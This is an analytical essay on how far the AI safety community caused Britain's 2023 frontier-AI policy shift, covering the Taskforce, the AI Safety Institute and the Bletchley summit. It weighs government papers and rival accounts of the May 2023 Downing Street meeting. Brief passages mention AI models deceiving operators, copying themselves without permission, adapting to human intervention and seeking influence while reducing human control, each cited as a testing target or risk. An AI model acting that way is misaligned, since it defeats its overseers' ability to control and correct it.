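# How far the AI safety community caused Britain's 2023 turn to frontier AI risk, the AI Safety Institute and the AI summits

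## What happened, and what a counterfactual question asks

In March 2023 the British government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) was to leave it to existing regulators and pass no new law. By early November Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and had got the United States and China to endorse a joint warning about the most advanced systems. It had also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests the most capable AI models.

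One explanation for such a quick change is the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates, funders and staff whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of them advised ministers, some took jobs in the new bodies, and others had spent years on arguments that ministers now began to repeat. But ChatGPT also reached the general public that year, and a government with no safety advocates around it would still have had to respond. How much the community caused is therefore a counterfactual question, a question about what would have happened if one factor had been absent. Here, that means estimating what a British government would have done in 2023 without the community's input.

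### The events in order

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), calls the release a watershed and reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023.

Sunak's government published its AI policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles to the uses of AI, not to the technology itself, and the government would not introduce new legislation at first.

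On 24 April ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce (the Taskforce) with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems like those that power ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement, so that Britain would have its own capability and widely adopt safe and reliable models.

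Two safety organisations published open letters in the same spring. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training runs larger than the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street that month.

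On 7 June, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit in the autumn on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems" (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Eleven days later, he appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce and made safety research a new priority for it (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

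The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. A minister said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". The frontier-risk turn is the change of policy between spring and autumn 2023 that put such risks at the centre.

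The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration includes a passage on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and a promise to meet again in 2024.

AISI came out of the Taskforce in the same week. Sunak had announced it on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from his technology secretary (Donelan, 2023). He launched it on the summit's closing day, with Hogarth still as chair.

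South Korea held the second summit in Seoul six months later, with Britain as co-chair. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement (Rachovitsa, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*). India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

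Labour won the election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, the institute's department, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that the Cabinet Office took over.

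### Who counts as the AI safety community

The core members of the AI safety community are easy to agree on. They include Paul Christiano, who joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023 and was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. They also include the two organisations behind the open letters and, by most definitions, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ritchie and his co-authors wrote their history there, which is a reason to read it with some care, although they discuss causes other than safety advocacy at length. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. But many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have no connection to that movement, and many of its members work on poverty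 or animal welfare.

The AI companies are harder to classify. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the extinction statement, and many of their staff share the concern behind it. But the companies also sell the technology and have a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt. When one of their heads urges a prime minister to take the risk seriously, an observer can count this as safety advocacy or as corporate lobbying, and the facts of the meeting are not enough to decide between the two.

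The community may also have influenced policy through civil servants who were not activists. For example, an official might have read the community's arguments about loss of control in 2021, found them convincing, and written a briefing on them in 2023. Without the community's writing, the official might not have written that briefing.

Hogarth is the hardest case. He signed the pause letter, and Ritchie and colleagues quote him on the race to build artificial general intelligence: "We are not powerless to slow down this race". When he took the Taskforce job, he said AI safety had been under-resourced. But he had also founded a concert-listings company and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual survey of the AI industry since 2018. He held stakes in AI companies, which he agreed to sell as a condition of the post. The announcement emphasised his commercial experience. A prime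 minister who wanted a well-connected investor to run a fast-moving public body could have picked him for that reason, and brought his views on safety into government only incidentally.

The answer depends heavily on who counts as part of the community. If it includes everyone who found the arguments persuasive, its influence on British policy is enormous almost by definition, because Sunak himself comes close to membership by the autumn. A narrower count, limited to people whose work or funding was mainly about catastrophic AI risk, is more useful. It makes the company heads a rival cause and Hogarth's appointment something to explain. The community may still have influenced policy through people it persuaded, but showing this requires evidence that they would have thought otherwise without it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, spent his career building neural networks and resigned from Google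 in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and it is not obvious that his alarm depended on any safety organisation.

The counterfactual must also specify when the community is removed from history. Ritchie and colleagues trace British worry about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* following in 2014 and the founding of OpenAI, as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, in 2015. If the community were removed from 2012, OpenAI and ChatGPT might never have existed, and the answer would be guesswork about a different decade. A manageable version leaves the world as it stood at the start of 2023, with the books written and the companies in business, and removes only what safety advocates, advisers, staff and funders then did to influence the British government. This version will understate the community's long-run influence, but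 it can be tested against evidence.

### Four outcomes and four kinds of effect

The question "Did the safety community cause it?" has no single answer, partly because "it" covers four outcomes: the turn to frontier risk, the founding of the AI Safety Institute, the Bletchley Declaration and the summit series. Each could have had different causes, and the community might have affected whether it happened, when it happened, what it contained or how long it lasted.

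The AI Safety Institute (AISI) shows why we should ask separately whether a body would have existed and what it would have done. By April 2023 the government had announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, which ministers had first mentioned in March in an update to their foreign and security strategy. Its stated purposes were mostly industrial: national capability, adoption and better public services. Seven months later the taskforce had become AISI, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". Its plans included testing whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself without permission. So a person could hold that the safety community had nothing to do with the existence of a well-funded British AI body but was almost entirely responsible for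 what the body ended up doing. That would be a large effect, but quite different from getting Britain to spend £100 million on AI.

The same distinction applies to the summits. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI, in London by the end of 2019. The committee showed little concern about superintelligence and thought the real risks "far more mundane". So people who did not share the safety community's main concern had suggested Britain as convenor five years before Bletchley. In 2023 the government set a date for a summit and changed the subject to frontier AI risk.

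The Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI names "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the safety community's own vocabulary, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Other paragraphs cover fairness, bias, privacy, human rights, and the gap between rich and poor countries, which were standard topics in earlier international texts on AI. Without the safety community, a British summit could well have produced some sort of declaration with those other paragraphs intact, so the frontier paragraph is the place to look for the community's effect.

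How long the turn to frontier risk lasted may be the most disputed part. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, sees the renaming of AISI and the refusal to sign in Paris as a sharp turn away from safety, which would mean that whatever the community achieved in 2023 had partly gone within sixteen months. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of a Commons committee, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. On his account, the name changed more than the work did. His department's statement to Parliament that month still warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

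### But-for causes, overdetermination and speed-ups

The usual test of causation, in law and in daily life, is the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, Britain's invitation to China was clearly a cause of China's endorsement of the Declaration. Conservative hawks opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less and invited it anyway. Without the invitation, China would not have sent a delegation to Bletchley or endorsed the Declaration.

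The same case shows that the test excludes little. Beijing's decision to accept was also a but-for cause, and the organisers had doubted that Beijing would accept. When an outcome needs several things at once, each is a but-for cause of the whole outcome, so the shares of credit add up to far more than 100%. An adviser, a minister, a Treasury official and a company that agreed to let outsiders test its models can each truthfully say that AISI would not exist without them.

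In the reverse situation, overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. The prime minister's personal attention to AI in the spring of 2023 may be an example. The June announcement of the summit mentions the experts' extinction warning, a discussion among the G7 leaders at Hiroshima, the meeting with the company heads, and the size of Britain's AI industry. If the G7 talks alone would have brought AI to Sunak's attention, and the popularity of ChatGPT alone would have done so too, then he would have been just as attentive without the extinction statement. Applying the but-for test to one cause at a time would then rule out all of them, even though something got his attention. We can instead remove causes in groups and see when the outcome changes. ChatGPT was enough to make a government care about AI, but it may not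 have been enough to make one care about loss of control.

A speed-up brings forward something that would have happened anyway. The summit is the natural candidate. Given the Lords' proposal and what AI companies released over the following years, Britain or another country might well have called a meeting on frontier AI by 2024 or 2025. If so, the community only made such a summit happen a year or two earlier.

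The value of a speed-up depends on what happened in the time gained, and is sometimes small. Within seven months of Bletchley, leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, and an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had issued the draft of its first scientific report on AI risk. Had the first summit been held twelve months later, in November 2024, it would have come after the election that Sunak lost and in the same month as an American presidential election. It is doubtful that the same countries would have agreed to the same words then. A delay can turn into a cancellation, so an influence that seems only to have sped something up may have affected whether it happened at all.

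None of these tests gives a plain yes or no for a single historical event, because nobody can rerun 2023, but one can estimate a probability. Call *p* the chance that an outcome would have come about without the community's input. Since the outcome did come about, the community's contribution to it is roughly 1 − *p*. If Britain had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of hosting some AI summit by the end of 2024 regardless, the community's contribution to the existence of a summit is roughly 30%. Its contribution to a summit about frontier risk might be much larger, because *p* is lower for the narrower outcome. Any such estimate is meaningless without a specified outcome and deadline.

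### Access, agreement and credit

Three sorts of evidence come up again and again in arguments about influence, and all of them are weaker than they look.

Access is the evidence most easily mistaken for proof of influence. Safety researchers sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, beside the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and a former head of the medical royal colleges. But ministers presented that board in September, three months after Sunak had announced the summit, so its members' seats cannot explain the announcement, though they may explain some of what AISI later did. Governments often decide on a course and then recruit people who know how to follow it. Even access that comes before a decision proves only that a person had the chance to persuade, and the security officials on the same board had at least as good a chance.

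Approving of the result is even weaker evidence of having caused it. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch announcement of November 2023, quotes praise from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from a start-up lobby group, the association of British universities and the government of Japan. Some twenty parties praised AISI in all, and it is unlikely that they all caused it. Advocates who asked for a policy before it happened have a stronger claim to influence than those who praised it afterwards, but ministers may have wanted it for their own reasons.

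Claims of credit also need checking. Organisations that depend on donations have a reason to tell donors that their work changed a government's mind, and former advisers have a reason to remember their own part as decisive. The government, for its part, said that leaving the European Union had left Britain free to act quickly. Denials of influence need the same checking, because once critics began to attack the safety community's closeness to government, its members had reason to play down what they had done, and ministers had reason to insist that they had made up their own minds.

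A record from the time would be stronger evidence if it showed someone making a then-unusual proposal that officials had not been considering, and the proposal appearing in policy soon afterwards with its particular details intact. Such evidence is rare in this history because much of the persuasion happened in private conversation. There are nine kinds of usable evidence, and each has a weakness that the others only partly make up for.

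| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government papers | When policy and its wording changed | They date a change without revealing who argued for it |
| Testimony of those involved | Who proposed what, and to whom | Memory and self-interest colour it |
| Records of posts and funding | Who had a route to decision-makers | A post may be the result of a decision already made |
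| Demands set beside results | Whose requests ministers met | Several groups asked for the same things |
| Signs of national interest | Whether ministers had reasons of their own | The same motive could have served a different AI policy |
| Conduct of other governments | What states did with less safety advocacy around them | Britain influenced them, and so did the community |
| Later summit texts | How long the concern with frontier risk lasted | Hosts and ruling parties changed at the same time |
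| The institute's record | Whether AISI kept its purpose | Good work after 2023 says little about who caused the founding |
| Surveys and criticism | What the early focus may have cost | Critics seldom spell out what would have happened instead |

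## What government papers show about when policy changed

British officials were writing about catastrophic AI risk two years before it became central to policy. In a short passage of the UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and a non-aligned one would pursue aims that its makers did not intend. Ministers asked the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, to coordinate a cross-departmental assessment of long-term risks, but provided no money for it. The last of the strategy's ten actions on governance, also unfunded, was to work with security officials and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic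 risks".

By contrast, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022) asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". It discussed large language models, four months before ChatGPT, but its concerns about them were leaked private data, offensive output and bias copied from the training data. Existing regulators would regulate AI, through guidance and voluntary measures where possible. So the idea of catastrophic risk had reached Whitehall by 2021, but it had little influence on regulatory policy a year later.

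### The white paper and the £100 million

Both papers had promised a white paper in 2022. It came out on 29 March 2023, but officials had probably settled most of its approach before ChatGPT existed, since its five principles are the July paper's six with the first two merged. However, its box on risk assessment has no obvious forerunner in the July paper. In it, the government proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which it classed as high in impact but low in probability. It added straight afterwards that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. The government gave the team no budget of its own in the box, but advertised £900 million for computing power in the foreword.

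So somebody probably put existential risk back into British policy between July 2022 and March 2023, in a minor place. The pause letter cannot have been the reason, because it came out at almost the same time as the white paper, as Armstrong, Cella and Thomas (2023) noted in *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper*, written for their law firm's clients. Ministers would have had no time to act on it. They would have had little more time to respond to GPT-4, which OpenAI released earlier that month. In its response to the white paper, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge quoted the sentence with approval and said it looked forward to advising on the new team. Safety researchers therefore noticed the sentence, but they may have had no part in writing it.

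ChatGPT came out four months before the white paper, early enough to influence the text, which said that language models had developed "beyond expectations". But ChatGPT had not persuaded ministers to do more than monitor foundation models. The white paper concluded, in a line that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on them.

The Taskforce announcement of 24 April is better evidence than the white paper of what ministers wanted after ChatGPT, because it was a fresh decision, while the white paper had been in preparation since 2021. The Taskforce's main aims were British capability and wide adoption, but Ritchie and colleagues also quote an ambition to become "a global standard bearer for AI safety", so the original £100 million had a safety purpose as well as an industrial one. However, ministers used "safe and reliable" to describe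 models that public services could use with confidence, and none of the quoted aims concerns systems that escape human control or help people make weapons.

The pause letter had been out for nearly four weeks by then. It may have encouraged ministers to mention safety more often, but it did not lead them to change what the money was for.

### Eight weeks in spring

By 18 June, ministers had reordered the Taskforce's priorities within its existing £100 million budget. The government's announcement of Ian Hogarth's appointment that day made safety research "a key focus for the Taskforce in the coming months", in preparation for the summit. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and AI companies had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary at the time, still spoke of delivering growth,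 and the announcement still listed building British capabilities among the Taskforce's jobs. It gave no figure for the share of the budget that would go to safety.

Judging by these texts, the policy changed between 24 April and 18 June, a period of 55 days. The June notice links the Taskforce's new priority to the summit, so ministers probably decided on both together. If so, the policy had changed by 7 June, when the summit was announced, which shortens the period to 44 days.

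Neither end of this interval is exact. Ministers decided to hold the summit some time before the government announced it on 7 June. Some officials may also have wanted a safety body before 24 April, but had either lost the argument over the first press notice or not yet had it. Press coverage helps only a little. The day after the extinction statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". But the article relied on the March white paper, and Downing Street could already have been planning a change.

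Two of the year's public shocks came during this interval. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became news at the start of May. The extinction statement, with more than 350 signatories, came out on 30 May, eight days before the summit announcement. Officials had time to cite the statement in the announcement, but little time to conceive an international summit, choose its subject and get approval. The statement may have settled a decision that was already close, or given ministers a convenient justification for one they had already made. Sunak also met the heads of three AI companies on 24 May, and the G7 summit at Hiroshima took place in the same weeks.

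Ministers did not wait for the formal responses to the white paper consultation before changing priorities, so those responses do not explain the change. The consultation closed on 21 June, according to the UK government (2023), three days after Hogarth's appointment and two weeks after the summit announcement. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, opens by noting how much had happened in AI since March, including greater concern about "societal-scale risks". If CLTR helped to bring about the June decisions, it did so by some means other than this submission.

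### From AGI to frontier AI

The June notice about Hogarth is surprisingly mild. It refers to "the risks surrounding AI" and "unique safety challenges", but does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". In the papers about the Taskforce and its successor, explicit language about severe risk first appeared after the decision to work on safety.

The government's vocabulary also changed. The 2021 strategy and the white paper had both associated extreme risk with AGI, which many experts thought remote or meaningless. By September, when DSIT added "Frontier" to the Taskforce's name, the official term was "frontier AI". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the term became common in 2023 through research on how to regulate the most powerful models, including some by their co-author Anderljung. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also used it for their new industry body,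 the Frontier Model Forum, so the government's use of the term doesn't show whether safety researchers or companies influenced it. The term also suited a government that favoured light regulation, because confining the problem to a handful of very large models meant that most AI firms could be left alone.

The UK government published its discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October, a week before the summit. In an annex with five scenarios for 2030, it noted the debate over AGI but set it aside, arguing that frontier models could be "disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky without being an AGI". A minister could now take severe risk seriously without taking a view on whether machines would match people at everything.

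AISI's founding paper, from the summit's closing day, is the first of these texts to turn the concern into a work programme. The UK government listed four areas for early tests: help for malicious users, such as with cyberattacks or biological weapons; harm to society; weak safeguards; and loss of control. It said "some experts" feared that losing control of advanced systems could have "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, back as technology secretary, called the existence of some risks "contentious and polarising". AISI would not be a regulator and would have no say over which models companies released.

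In the same paper, ministers completed the change of purpose that had begun in June. The Taskforce's original work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability moved to other parts of DSIT, while AISI kept the safety research. Ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if AISI could show it still needed the money. They also described the whole initial £100 million as funding for AI safety, and the Taskforce as "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI". Neither description fits the April announcement, and anyone who read only the November paper would conclude that Britain had set out to build a safety body.

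Policy on legislation hardly changed during this period. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak complained that companies were "marking their own homework" but held that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which was also the position of the March white paper. The turn to frontier risk produced a testing body and a diplomatic programme but no new legal duties for AI companies.

| Date | Paper or event | Place of severe risk | Who received the task, and money |
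|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | National AI Strategy | Long-term risk from AGI, near the end | Office for AI; no sum |
| July 2022 | Paper on regulation | Regulators to put high risks before hypothetical ones | Existing regulators; no sum |
| November 2022 | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | | |
| March 2023 | *OpenAI releases GPT-4* | | |
| 29 March 2023 | White paper | One example in a box | Central risk team; no sum |
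| Late March 2023 | *Pause letter* | | |
| 24 April 2023 | Taskforce announcement | Safety mentioned beside capability and adoption | Taskforce; £100 million |
| Early May 2023 | *Hinton's departure from Google* | | |
| 30 May 2023 | *Extinction statement* | | |
| 7 June 2023 | Summit announcement | Risks of AI, "including frontier systems" | Britain as host |
| 18 June 2023 | Notice of Hogarth's appointment | Safety research "a key focus" | Taskforce; the same £100 million |
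| 7 September 2023 | Renaming of the Taskforce | Threats to public safety and global security | Taskforce; the same budget |
| 25 October 2023 | Discussion paper | The main subject | Background for the summit |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signatory governments; no sum |
| 2 November 2023 | AISI founding paper | Loss of control among four test areas | AISI; yearly funding to 2030, with a condition |

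### How the Declaration lost the word "dangerous"

The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to little. They agreed to identify shared risks from frontier AI, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies at home that "may differ based on national circumstances". They also backed an international research network. The declaration gives companies developing frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but no government promised to enforce this.

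An earlier draft, dated 16 October, shows what Britain had hoped to get. British officials had circulated it to the other governments, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted parts of it. The National (2023) also printed the passage on loss of control. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

| Point | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
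|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weight of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
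| Systems whose makers bear most responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Measures of risk | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General standard for AI | "must be" safe and trustworthy | "should be" safe and trustworthy |

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the extracts that Bloomberg published but not in the final text. The most important omission is the clause about systems that seek influence for themselves. That idea is the core of the safety community's argument about catastrophe, in which an AI acquires power because power helps with almost any goal. A government could sign the final wording while thinking only of software that misunderstands instructions. One contributor to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that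 the text stopped short of mentioning AI takeover, but still gave the wording "maybe B+" and thought the list of signatories was very good.

The final text kept the draft's phrase about catastrophic harm and its concern with cybersecurity and biotechnology almost unchanged. Additions are harder to prove because the press printed only extracts of the draft. The final text includes a definition of frontier AI that the corresponding sentence in the draft lacks. It also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which is the language of Britain's white paper. The next sentence allows for classifying risks under national law. Milligan and Deutsch had reported that the European Commission wanted the text to fit its AI legislation, and this sentence would do that.

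The extracts do not show who asked for the softer wording. Fortune (2023) pointed to a flurry of lobbying before the event, and more than two dozen governments had to agree on the text. A change of mind within the British government is the least likely explanation. British ministers published AISI's founding paper a day after the Declaration, without needing any other government's agreement, and it set out plans for tests for systems that adapt to human attempts to intervene. The Declaration therefore understates how far the British government's position had moved by November.

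### What the order of events rules out

Ministers announced the £100 million five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement did not prompt the funding. The September renaming and the October discussion paper followed from the decision to hold a summit on AI risk, so they cannot have caused it.

ChatGPT is harder to rule out as the cause by timing, because it was released before every decision of 2023. But the two policies that ministers announced in the next five months were a white paper that advised waiting and a taskforce meant mainly for capability and adoption. If public excitement about chatbots was enough by itself to turn the government towards catastrophic risk, it took a long time to do so. Something that happened in May, or that ministers came to understand then, probably made the difference.

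The papers cannot show what caused the change in policy. Hinton's warning, the G7 meeting, the talks with company heads, the extinction statement and any private advice all came within the same few weeks, and some of them influenced each other. The safety community had more time to influence the design of AISI. Four and a half months passed between Hogarth's appointment and the founding paper, and for part of that time safety researchers were working inside the Taskforce or advising it.

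The 2021 passage could support either side. A government that had promised to study catastrophic risk might have returned to the subject after ChatGPT without anyone's urging. But in the eighteen months before the white paper, the promise had led to very little in public policy, except perhaps one sentence about a monitoring team. By itself, the promise gave little reason to expect a summit and a permanent testing body within eight months of the white paper.

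## What the people involved say caused the summit

Rishi Sunak traces the summit to a meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In May 2026 he appeared on *Tools and Weapons*, a podcast presented by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who had attended the summit at Bletchley Park. Smith asked what had inspired it, and Sunak replied that "there was a particular moment that led to the summit", referring to that meeting, according to the transcript of the episode, *AI's Mythos Moment*.

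By Sunak's account, the three men told him that their technology was improving so quickly that it surprised even them. They also said that it would bring new risks during his time in office, and that political leaders should start thinking about them. Sunak reflected overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He wanted world leaders to have a forum for AI, as they have the G7 for other matters, but with company heads included because private firms were building the technology.

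His account, if right, fills a gap in the government's papers. The meeting took place on 24 May, during the weeks when the policy changed and a fortnight before the summit announcement. If he is right, the heads of three AI companies were the immediate cause, and safety advocates, narrowly defined, contributed only indirectly. But other accounts of the meeting differ from his on who raised the risks and who first thought of a summit.

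### Four accounts of 24 May

The earliest account is the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the company heads that Downing Street published on the day of the meeting. It reports a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but does not record who raised them. It does not mention a summit, but it reports Sunak's view that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter, as the G7 had agreed, and that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion".

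In other respects, the statement followed the government's policy of that spring. Sunak defended the March white paper's approach as agile. The company heads agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce on British capability and better public services, and the paragraph about this work covered safety in one sentence at the end. So on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out, the government was willing to talk publicly about existential threats but had not yet announced any new policy on them.

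TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the meeting, based on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. The conversation began politely, with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He was worried by a declaration they had signed, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and asked why they had signed it. He invited them to a summit Britain was already planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let the government examine new models before release.

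Ritchie and colleagues give a third version, in which the company heads discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. They cite only a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt for this, so their account is only as reliable as his sources. Sunak was the last to give his version, three years after the meeting.

| Account | Who raised the risks | Where the idea of a summit came from |
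|---|---|---|
| UK government, May 2023 | Not stated | No summit mentioned, but Britain "well placed to lead" |
| Ritchie and colleagues, 2025, following Politico | Not stated | The company heads argued for one |
| TIME, January 2025 | Sunak, to his visitors' surprise | The government was already planning one |
| Sunak on Tools and Weapons, May 2026 | The company heads | Sunak, by the next day |

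The accounts therefore disagree about whether the idea of a summit came before, during or after the meeting. If the company heads proposed the summit, or frightened Sunak into proposing it, the companies were the immediate cause. If Sunak had a plan before they arrived, the cause came earlier in the spring, and possible causes include his officials, his own reading, the press and anyone from the safety community who had his staff's attention.

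### Can more than one of them be right?

The declaration that Sunak supposedly asked about in TIME's version must be the extinction statement, but that was not published until 30 May, after the meeting. The three men may already have signed it by then, and Sunak may have seen it early. In that case somebody had shown an unpublished document from a safety organisation to the prime minister or his staff. If one of the organisers did so, it would be unusually direct evidence of the safety community's access to Downing Street, but it could as easily have been one of the companies.

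It seems more likely that TIME's sources, speaking well over a year later, mixed up the meeting with the following week's news. This weakens the rest of their account, because people who misdated the statement by a week could also have misdated the planning of the summit.

Sunak's chronology also has a weakness. The joint statement released on the day of the meeting, before his overnight reflection, already claimed that Britain was well placed to lead. Four parties had to agree on its text, so officials had probably drafted at least some of it in advance. The ambition to lead an international effort on AI safety therefore came before that night. Sunak may still have decided the next morning that the effort should take the form of a gathering of leaders in Britain, with the companies present.

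Two weeks is a short time to go from that thought to a public announcement, but a prime minister who cared enough could have done it, particularly if officials had already sketched something similar. The announcement only had to promise a summit in the autumn. Sunak was in Washington when the news came out, and he recalls that President Biden gave his support during the visit and promised to send the vice-president.

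Much of this could be true at once. Officials may have floated a British-led meeting on AI safety in mid-May as one option among several. The company heads, hearing that Britain wanted to lead, may then have encouraged it to convene other governments, and Sunak may have made up his mind overnight. In that case they would all be giving honest accounts, with the officials remembering a plan that already existed, the executives remembering that they suggested it, and Sunak remembering that he decided.

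The disagreement about who raised the risks is harder to resolve. If the executives had come specifically to warn the prime minister, they would hardly have been surprised that he wanted to discuss the dangers. Either Sunak has overstated the executives' role in raising the risks, or TIME's sources overstated his.

### The nervousness inside government

When Smith asked whether anyone had resisted the plan, Sunak said the only pushback came from inside the British government, where people were "a little bit nervous" about holding a global summit on a new topic within six months. He compared their reaction to *Yes, Prime Minister*, the television comedy in which civil servants call a decision brave when they think it foolish.

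Sunak had told a similar story at the New Delhi summit in February. Business Today's *'If i can survive dinner with my in-laws…'* (2026) reports him recalling scepticism about whether politicians and entrepreneurs would understand each other. He said his own advisers had been concerned about putting him in a room full of top engineers. These doubts were partly about Sunak himself, while the ones he described in May were about organisation and time. Nobody in either account objected that the risks were imaginary or that Britain should be promoting AI instead.

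Sunak has an obvious reason to like this story, since it shows him pressing on while others hesitated. It still suggests that officials would not have organised this kind of summit, on this timetable, on their own. If they were nervous even under a determined prime minister, they would probably have settled for something smaller under an indifferent one, such as a ministerial meeting or a session at the G7.

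Outside observers agree about Sunak's determination. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, calls the summit Sunak's "brainchild" and sees it partly as a bid for a political legacy. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets the jobs of former ministers, calls him "the driving force" behind it in a letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). But a prime minister can adopt somebody else's proposal, champion it against his own staff and truthfully say that it would not have happened without him.

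### What other insiders have said

The people who carried out the plan are better witnesses to what happened after the decision to hold a summit than to the decision itself. Matt Clifford, an investor who co-founded the start-up programme Entrepreneur First, was Sunak's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the summit, according to Lawfare's *Matt Clifford on China AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*. TIME credits him with leading the negotiations there. Smith remembers meeting Sunak's advisers at Microsoft's headquarters as they travelled round the world to see governments and companies. Their work helps to explain why so many countries came and signed, but they did it after Sunak had decided to hold a summit.

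Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, told the New York Times that he took part because he believed in "getting the technology right" and thought government had a role in this. The article also appeared in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and called selling his stake an "expensive" choice. His willingness to bear that cost suggests that he was sincere, but this does not show who persuaded Sunak, who had already announced the summit when he appointed Hogarth.

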